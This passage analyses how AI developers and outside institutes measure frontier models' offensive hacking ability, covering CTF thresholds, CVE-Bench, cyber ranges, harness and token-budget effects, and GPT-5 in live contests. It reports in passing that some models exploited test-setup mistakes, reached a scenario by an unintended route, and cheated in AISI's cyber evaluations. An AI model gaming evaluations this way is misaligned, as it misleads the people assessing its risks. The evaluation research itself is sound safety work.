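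OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 CVE-Bench tasks, leaving out the rest because of technical problems. The model got a general description of its goal but not of the vulnerability, and it had to probe the application remotely without seeing the source code. OpenAI reported pass@1 because an attacker who needs many tries is more likely to be noticed. Codex-Max scored 80%, up from 53% for GPT-5-Codex.

OpenAI judged that too inconsistent for High, since Codex-Max still failed one attempt in five on vulnerabilities the company's experts considered relatively straightforward. The benchmark covers only web applications, and its vulnerabilities are publicly known, so they may have appeared in a model's training data.

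On the cyber range, OpenAI dropped one old scenario and added four new ones. It now counted a scenario as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 trials. Codex-Max passed all four remaining old scenarios, while GPT-5-Codex had passed two and GPT-5 none. The three models rank in the same order as on the capture-the-flag exercises, which makes it more likely that the rise to 76% reflects a real improvement. Codex-Max also passed two of the new scenarios. It got through a third partly by an unintended route and failed the fourth, which required it to control a machine over an unreliable connection.

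Passing a scenario on the range is weak evidence that a model succeeds consistently, because a model with a 5% chance of success per trial would pass 56% of the time. The range also has no defenders to interrupt an attack, and its networks have fewer distractions than real ones.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decided that Codex-Max did not meet the criteria for High. OpenAI reported that the 76% score was below its capture-the-flag threshold. In the summer, the experiment by Wallace and colleagues had suggested that the threshold might be 75%. Either that guess was wrong or OpenAI had raised the threshold.

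The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that a model that excels at every test should be rated at least High, and that OpenAI needed harder tests if it thought these scores did not justify that rating. OpenAI had written in the card that excelling on all three tests is "necessary but not sufficient" for High, because none of them involves a hardened target.

OpenAI is right that a model could do well on all three tests and still fail against a defended network. But if no result on these tests can show that a model is High, the tests can only rule that rating out, and they can't do that for a model that passes all three. OpenAI would then need harder tests or have to assume the model is High. The Safety Advisory Group agreed with Mowshowitz about the tests' difficulty and recommended making them harder.

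### GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex

In its 10 December post, OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model could reach High. The next day it released GPT-5.2 and concluded that the model had no plausible chance of reaching High. Like Codex-Max, GPT-5.2 had a professional score below the High threshold. It scored 11 points lower than Codex-Max on CVE-Bench, a gap OpenAI linked to Codex-Max's ability to work across several context windows.

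GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of GPT-5.2 for programming that also used compaction, followed a week later. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes it as the strongest model so far on the professional exercises, which puts it above 76%, and attributes this partly to compaction. But the model passed only 8 of 11 range scenarios, while Codex-Max passed 9. OpenAI again decided that the model was not consistent enough to be rated High.

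| Published | Model | Professional exercises | CVE-Bench | Range scenarios passed | Treated as High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 76% | 80% | 9 of 15 | No |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Below High threshold | 69% | 7 of 11 | No |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Highest so far | 87% | 8 of 15 | No |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Level with GPT-5.2-Codex | 90% | 12 of 15 | Yes |
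| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Charted without comment | Below GPT-5.3-Codex | 11 of 15 | Yes |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Saturated | Slightly above earlier models | 14 of 15 | Yes |

The range results in the table use the February 2026 version, which had 15 scenarios. OpenAI added four of these that month and did not run GPT-5.2 on them. The additions greatly affected older models' scores. Codex-Max's pass rate fell from 82% in December to 60% in February only because it failed all four new scenarios.

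### The first model treated as High

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. But it was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three tests, so OpenAI could no longer rule out that it had, and applied the safeguards as a precaution.

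This came close to what Mowshowitz had asked for. OpenAI still described passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, yet it now treated a model that passed all of them as if it had earned that rating.

GPT-5.3-Codex scored about the same as the model before it on the capture-the-flag exercises, and OpenAI saw no material change in peak performance. If OpenAI kept its threshold the same, that threshold was above 76% and no higher than roughly the score the two models shared.

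The difference on CVE-Bench was also small. GPT-5.2-Codex missed the threshold, apparently with 87%, and GPT-5.3-Codex passed it with 90%. Each model made three attempts at each of 34 tasks, so the gap was about three successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be chance.

The range provides better evidence of progress. GPT-5.3-Codex passed five scenarios that GPT-5.2-Codex had failed, including three that no earlier model had passed. In one of these, it had to work out that it needed to analyze a program, a step that a capture-the-flag exercise would have specified. GPT-5.2-Codex passed only one scenario that GPT-5.3-Codex failed, and OpenAI had since fixed a flaw in that scenario. With that scenario excluded, the models differ on five scenarios, all in favor of GPT-5.3-Codex. If the two were equally good, all five differences would favor the same model one time in sixteen.

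GPT-5.3-Codex also exploited mistakes in the test setup of two range scenarios. After OpenAI fixed the mistakes, the model passed one scenario by the intended route and failed the other.

GPT-5.3-Codex did not show a similar improvement in Irregular's tests. It averaged 86% on network attacks, 72% on vulnerabilities and 53% on evasion, while GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had not treated as High, averaged 100%, 80% and 53%. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved none of the tasks in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of multi-stage operations.

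The harness again makes the comparison uncertain. Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's Codex software and the GPT-5.2 models in its own. GPT-5.3-Codex often gave up or asked for hints, against its instructions, and Irregular had to restart it. Scores for the same model also changed after December. GPT-5.2 fell from 73% to 53% on evasion, and GPT-5.2-Codex fell from 79% to 68% on network attacks. The December average for GPT-5.2-Codex left out easy exercises, so if anything it should have been lower than the later one. These changes are too large for Irregular's averages to show which of these models was better.

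Treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High was therefore a precaution based on thin evidence. That seems right for a safety decision, because wrongly clearing a dangerous model would probably do more harm than adding unnecessary safeguards. But the change in rating does not show that hacking ability jumped between December and February.

### Saturation

GPT-5.4, released in March, was the first general-purpose OpenAI model with the safeguards for High cybersecurity capability. It met all three thresholds, although it did slightly worse than GPT-5.3-Codex on CVE-Bench and passed one fewer range scenario. OpenAI charted the professional scores but did not discuss them. On CyScenarioBench, GPT-5.4 solved 5 of 11 tasks at least once, with an average success rate of 11%.

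In April, OpenAI declared the professional exercises saturated. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) still charts the scores, but OpenAI did not run the test on GPT-5.5 Pro, a setting that uses more computing power, because GPT-5.5 had already saturated it.

The models still scored differently on other tests. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of the 15 range scenarios, three more than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI attributed the gain to persistence. GPT-5.5 solved 7 of the 11 CyScenarioBench tasks, with an average success rate of 26%. It also solved all of Irregular's shorter exercises, including three that GPT-5.4 had failed.

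In November, Irregular had concluded that Codex-Max would give a moderately skilled attacker only limited help. It now found that GPT-5.5 significantly helped novices and moderately skilled attackers, and could assist experts. It thought the model might remove some bottlenecks by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. That is close to OpenAI's definition of High. Irregular still saw weaknesses in the model in areas such as operational security.

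OpenAI now had to decide whether the model was Critical. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, develop working exploits of every severity for unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Capture-the-flag exercises can't settle this, because their designers choose the weaknesses and the routes to the flag in advance.

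OpenAI therefore gave GPT-5.5 a more open-ended test, called VulnLMP, on real, widely used software, including browsers. Models can pursue many leads in parallel for days, and a separate check has to confirm that any flaw they find has a real effect on security. GPT-5.5 found credible flaws and made partial progress toward exploiting some of them, but it did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. Its main weakness was judging which leads were worth pursuing. OpenAI took the result as evidence that the model was High but not Critical.

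OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) similarly concludes that the two larger models in that family could find vulnerabilities and parts of exploits but could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by themselves. OpenAI also began to report performance as a curve across levels of reasoning effort instead of as a single score. The curve shows how much results depend on reasoning effort, but it is harder to compare with the single percentages in earlier cards.

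The professional exercises could not have shown much improvement after GPT-5.5, even though OpenAI's models kept getting better at hacking. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, far above GPT-5.6, so that test can no longer measure improvement either. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, which can still measure large improvements. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that after Astra reached Critical, OpenAI imposed stricter security for work on the model, including isolated test environments and limits on its network access and tools.

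## Outside tests that keep the tasks or the model fixed

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept changing their exercises, harnesses and budgets while their models improved, so readers can rarely tell from the companies' own scores how much of a change came from the model. Outside testers separated these effects better by keeping either the tasks or the model fixed. Government institutes ran several companies' models on the same exercises, and researchers ran a single model under different conditions. In these tests, a better harness or a larger budget added as much to a score as a new generation of model, and sometimes more.

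### The joint American and British tests

The American and British AI safety institutes tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. They compared it with o1-preview, GPT-4o and its own June version (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). In a December report, they added a pre-release version of o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

The American institute used all 40 Cybench tasks. Each model had ten attempts at each task and could send up to 100 messages per attempt, with one tool call per message.

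| Model | Single-attempt average, November | Single-attempt average, December | Solved within ten attempts, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Not tested | 34.5% ± 7.1 | 18 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 26.5% ± 6.6 | 29.8% ± 6.9 | 14 of 40 |
| o1-preview | 25.8% ± 6.5 | 25.8% ± 6.5 | 14 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | 25.3% ± 6.4 | 26.2% ± 6.5 | 13 of 40 |
| GPT-4o | 19.0% ± 5.4 | 21.0% ± 5.8 | 11 of 40 |

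The table reports standard errors, not 95% intervals. If we treat the results as independent, even the 13.5-point gap between o1 and GPT-4o is within the margin of error of about 18 points.

But the models attempted the same tasks, and the institute published results for each task, which OpenAI's cards don't include. o1 solved every task that any other model solved. It also solved seven that GPT-4o failed. Two equally good models would produce a result that one-sided only one time in 64, so o1 was very probably better than GPT-4o. It solved four more tasks than the upgraded Claude or o1-preview, a gap that two equally good models would produce by luck one time in eight. Three of its solves were cryptography tasks that no other model managed. The data don't show whether o1-preview was better or worse than either version of Claude.

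The British institute chose its own 47 exercises, of which 32 were privately written and 15 came from CSAW, a public competition. Experts rated each exercise by the skill it requires. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer new to security, an apprentice has one to three years' experience in the field, and a practitioner has three to ten. With ten attempts per exercise, the upgraded Claude solved 90% of the non-expert exercises and o1 79%.

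The December report gives o1 a score of 46% at the apprentice level in its summary, the same as Claude, but 36% in its results section. That level had 13 exercises, so 46% would be six of them, but no whole number out of 13 comes to 36%. The 36% may have been copied by mistake from o1's score for discovering vulnerabilities, which is the same number. With either figure, the British institute found o1 within the margin of error of the best other models.

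So o1 led on Cybench but not on the British institute's exercises, where Claude was, if anything, slightly ahead. This could be chance, or Claude may have been relatively better at the kinds of exercise the institute chose.

### How the developers' cards compare

In OpenAI's December card, o1 scored below o1-preview on all three tiers, with 13% against 16% on the professional tier. In the American institute's tests, o1 scored higher than o1-preview. The institutes had adapted their harness to o1's trouble with tool calls and formatting by changing prompts and adding simple ways to recover from errors. Their result fits OpenAI's explanation that o1 was poor at following instructions, and suggests that o1 was more capable than its scores in OpenAI's harness showed. The result doesn't prove this, because the exercises were different and the checkpoints may have been too.

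Comparing cards across companies would have been more misleading. On shared tasks, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 were close, and o1 did better on Cybench. But Anthropic later reported that Sonnet solved 41% of Cybench, and OpenAI reported 13% for o1 on the professional tier of its test set. Someone who took both as scores on professional-level exercises would have concluded that Claude was far ahead.

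Anthropic ran 34 of the 40 Cybench tasks, and the upgraded Claude solved 14 (41%). In the joint tests in December, the American institute ran all 40, and the same model again solved 14 (35%). If they were the same 14, Claude solved none of the six tasks that Anthropic left out, and omitting them accounts for the whole difference between the two percentages.

The joint tests were not neutral between companies either. The institutes tuned their harnesses particularly for the two versions of Claude in November and made special adaptations for o1 in December. They warned that their results were not a reliable comparison of capabilities. Still, these two reports are the best evidence from 2024 on how OpenAI's and Anthropic's models compared, because anyone outside the companies can see which tasks each model solved and under what limits.

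### AISI's exercises since 2024

The British institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), has continued to test new models on its own exercises. In 2024, only two of its 47 exercises were at the expert level, and the upgraded Claude solved one at the practitioner level, which was a notable result then. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that the best models frequently complete apprentice-level exercises and occasionally complete expert ones, which require ten years' experience.

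Soon afterwards AISI tested GPT-5.5. Press reports of that test, on a suite of 95 exercises, give these average success rates for the expert level:

| Model | Expert level |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% ± 8.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% ± 8.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% |

All four percentages correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 105, the total for five attempts at each of 21 exercises. An error of 8 points is about the size expected for a standard error with so few exercises.

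GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview are therefore tied. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* also describes them as similar in level. If the errors on the two lower scores are similar, the margin of error on any difference is about 24 points for independent results, or about 17 if the models' results on the same exercises have a correlation of 0.5. GPT-5.5 led GPT-5.4 by 19 points and Opus 4.7 by 23. Both leads fall between those margins, so GPT-5.5 was probably better than both models. Mythos Preview was probably also better than Opus 4.7, which it led by 20 points, but its 16-point lead over GPT-5.4 is less certain.

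Even these rough comparisons were no longer available from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose main capture-the-flag tests were saturated by then.

AISI also summarizes progress as a time horizon. It estimates how long each exercise would take a skilled human, then finds the length at which a model has an 80% chance of success. With a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* notes that AISI had put the doubling time at eight months as recently as November 2025.

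GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview then exceeded the faster trend. It is hard to tell by how much because, according to AISI, they succeeded almost every time on the longest exercises in the suite, and the longest takes a human only 12 hours. These near-perfect results seem at odds with success rates of around 70% at the expert level. The longest exercises may not require the most expertise, or AISI may have drawn the two results from different sets of exercises.

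Testing models on the same tasks also allows comparisons with models whose developers publish little. AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Cheating can still distort scores on fixed exercises. In July 2026 AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

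### The same model in different harnesses

The American institute's results can also serve as an experiment on the harness, because Zhang and colleagues had already run some of the same models on the same 40 tasks. They measured 10.0% for o1-preview and 17.5% for the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a difference of three tasks. In November, the institute measured 25.8% for o1-preview and 25.3% for Claude on a single attempt, so Claude no longer led.

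The institute gave models 100 messages instead of 15 rounds, and let them see everything they had done instead of only the last three exchanges. It had also fixed bugs in some tasks, which may explain part of the rise. But when it counted only solutions reached within 15 messages, all the success rates fell significantly. o1-preview gained about 16 points from the change of test, more than its 7-point lead over GPT-4o in the institute's November test.

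Scores also changed between the institute's two reports, though the limits on attempts and messages were the same. On one web task, the June Claude succeeded in four of ten attempts in the first report and all ten in the second. The changes mostly averaged out, and no model's overall score changed by more than about 3 points.

A more systematic test comes from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. After nearly doubling GPT-4o's score on InterCode-CTF with a better harness, Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade changed one part of their best setup at a time, always with five attempts per exercise:

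| Change to the best setup | Exercises solved |
|---|---|
| None | 81 of 85 |
| Smaller GPT-4o-mini in place of GPT-4o | 71 of 85 |
| No fixed structure for the model's replies | 73 of 85 |
| 10 turns per attempt instead of 30 | 77 of 85 |
| No additional software on the test machine | 78 of 85 |
| No planning step | 78 of 85 |
| Commands cut off after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 of 85 |
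| GPT-4o instead of o1-preview for the plan | 79 of 85 |

Of the changes made one at a time, only the smaller model and the missing reply structure made much difference. This may be partly because the exercises were easy enough that the model could make up for a missing tool or a shorter attempt.

With the basic harness and one attempt at each exercise, GPT-4o solved 26 exercises and o1-preview, a newer generation of model, solved 49 of the same set, a difference of 23. GPT-4o solved 36 more exercises with the better harness, even though the researchers gave it half as many attempts as in the basic test. Surprisingly, the older GPT-4 solved 40 exercises with the basic harness and one attempt at each, 14 more than GPT-4o.

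Turtayev and colleagues developed their harness by studying the model's failures on the same benchmark, and they installed software it had tried to use there. The gain would probably be smaller on exercises they had not seen. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 would probably also gain less from a better harness than GPT-4o did, because newer models are better at recovering from a badly formatted command or a missing tool.

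### What an attacker could add for $36

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, studied how much an attacker could improve a model with a little computing power and no outside help. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, which anyone can download and modify. To avoid tuning on the test, they divided 90 InterCode exercises into 54 for development and 36 for testing.

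They tested five methods an attacker could use: running more attempts, allowing more rounds in each attempt, having the model revise its own prompt after each failure, training the model on its own successful attempts, and having it redesign the sequence of steps it follows. With one attempt of up to 20 rounds, the model's initial success rate on the test exercises was 58%. Using eight hours on an H100, a common AI chip, the best method raised the rate to above 81%, a relative improvement of more than 40%, at a cost of under $36.

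Revising the prompt worked best. It beat the same number of independent attempts because the model could learn from its failures. Pass@k does not capture this gain, which is a weakness when it is used to measure risk. OpenAI's 12 attempts and Anthropic's 30 all started from the same prompt, but a real attacker would not keep starting over in the same way.

Training on just 33 successful attempts also helped. Longer training further raised the single-attempt success rate on the development exercises but made the model's attempts more alike, so extra attempts helped less. A developer reporting only pass@1 would have preferred the longer training, while one reporting pass@12 might have preferred the shorter.

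The 40% figure reflects both better use of each attempt and the benefit of more attempts, because the researchers compared the best result from many attempts with the average of one. That comparison suits an attacker who has a copy of a program and can keep trying to break it, but it overstates the risk to a system that locks an account after several failed logins, where the attacker may get only one chance. There, the attacker has to improve the model beforehand, which takes more computing power and helps less.

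Wei and colleagues recommend that developers increase the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops rising, and that developers show it has stopped. None of the cards they reviewed, including those for o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, varied the number of rounds.

### Larger token budgets

Message limits mattered less for earlier models. In the joint report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cutting the limit from 100 messages to 50 lowered Claude's success rate by less than one percentage point. A month later, o1 kept solving more tasks at message counts where the other models had mostly stopped improving. This trend continued with later models.

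AISI and Irregular each reran some of their private exercises with much larger budgets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used a form of compaction so the models could keep working. Models released before November 2025 did better with the larger budgets, and those released that month improved more. Models solved about 8% of AISI's exercises only after using between 10 and 50 million tokens.

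AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. That is between four and five doublings, each adding a little over 5 points, so the next 5 points would require another 50 million tokens per attempt.

Even with AISI's 50-million-token limit, an average attempt cost about $10 and none cost more than $60, which many attackers could afford. Irregular proposes reporting the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If attempts cost $10 each and one in ten works, a success costs $100. Unlike pass@k, this number falls when a model becomes more reliable, and it rises if a larger budget is mostly wasted on attempts that have already gone wrong.

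McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, analyzed AISI's results for ten OpenAI and Anthropic models, from o3 to Mythos Preview. Each model had five attempts at each of 71 capture-the-flag exercises, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten models' scores were still rising at the token limit, so even these scores are lower bounds.

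Newer models could solve more exercises, especially hard ones. They also succeeded more often on the exercises within their reach, and used fewer tokens when they did. The researchers counted an exercise as within reach only if the model solved it in at least two of its five attempts, which excludes most lucky successes. These results describe progress more fully than any developer's card does, because a single percentage can rise for any of these reasons. Despite the average gains, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

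Cybench results show a similar pattern. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) ran several models in one harness and counted a solution only if the model had spent less than a set amount on the task. Success rose steadily with the spending limit. On defensive tasks, where models investigated records of an attack, the strongest models were close to their best results after about 20 tool calls.

### Comparing the budget with a generation of models

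AISI's time horizons can be used to compare the effect of a higher token limit with progress in the models. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened one recent model's horizon sixfold, from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, and the best models' sevenfold, from about 2 hours to 14. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, new models would have taken about a year to achieve the same increase at the lower limit.

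The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest exercise takes 12 hours. But the effect would be large even without it. A year of progress covers most of the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, or between o3 and GPT-5.4. So a developer that gave a new model 20 times the old one's budget could report what looked like a year of progress even if the new model were no better.

Newer models gain more from a large token budget, so keeping the budget small for every model doesn't solve the problem. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. This is because the tokens needed for an exercise rise almost in proportion to the time a human would take, so a small budget cuts short the long exercises that only the newest models could have finished.

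McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing generations at the same budget, and at many budgets rather than one. OpenAI has partly done this with its curves for GPT-5.6 across levels of reasoning effort, but they would be more useful if OpenAI ran the older models the same way.

These findings also help explain OpenAI's jump from 27% for GPT-5 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had up to ten context windows per attempt. GPT-5 would probably have scored higher with that many context windows. But the models from before November 2025 gained less from large budgets than the newer ones did, even in the same kind of harness, so some of the rise probably comes from the newer model using long attempts better.

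### GPT-5 in live contests

Some of the exercises in these tests were public, so models might have seen the solutions. To avoid this, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov entered OpenAI's GPT-5 in three live contests with new exercises (*GPT-5 at CTFs*, 2025).

| Contest | Place | Share of teams behind GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| ASIS CTF Quals | 25th of 368 | 93% |
| CorCTF | 49th of 474 | 90% |
| snakeCTF Quals | 43rd of 518 | 92% |

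The researchers, also from Palisade, used almost no harness. They pasted each exercise into ChatGPT and asked for a full solution, or used OpenAI's coding agent Codex. When a solution failed, they showed ChatGPT the error message and it corrected the mistake. In one ASIS cryptography exercise, GPT-5 Pro, a more powerful setting of the model, needed two requests and 35 minutes. Only 32 teams solved it. The fastest took 25 minutes, and half took almost six hours or longer.

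This is strong evidence that GPT-5 could solve some difficult exercises without having seen the answers. GPT-5 may have learned the general techniques in training, but its human competitors knew them too. The result also suggests that the low score OpenAI reported for GPT-5 on the professional tier, 27%, does not mean the model was weak by human standards, since many human teams also fail most of the exercises in a hard contest.

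The rank is harder to interpret. GPT-5 solved only ten exercises across all three contests. Reworr and colleagues stress that at ASIS it finished between the teams then ranked third and seventh in the world. But a team ranked third would not normally finish 24th. That team may have entered with few members or stopped early, so the result does not show that GPT-5 was as good as the team at full strength.

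The percentages depend on which teams are counted. The 368 teams at ASIS were those that solved at least one exercise. GPT-5 beat 97% of all 715 teams that registered. Some of the teams were probably using AI too. Reworr and colleagues saw at least a quarter of participants using it at another event. A rank against such teams is not a clean comparison with unaided humans, and the comparison will get worse as more players use AI.

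Speed also affected the standings. GPT-5 was in the top three for a third of the ASIS contest, then fell back as human teams kept solving exercises that it could not. Claude had fallen back in the same way at Airbnb's contest. Both models would have ranked much higher in a three-hour contest than in a two-day one, even though they could solve the same exercises.

Live contests can rank models against each other only if the models enter the same contest. Claude scored zero in the DEF CON qualifier and GPT-5 placed 25th at ASIS, but these were different contests, with different opponents and different amounts of human help. Nobody can repeat a contest with another model under the same conditions, because players publish their solutions afterward.
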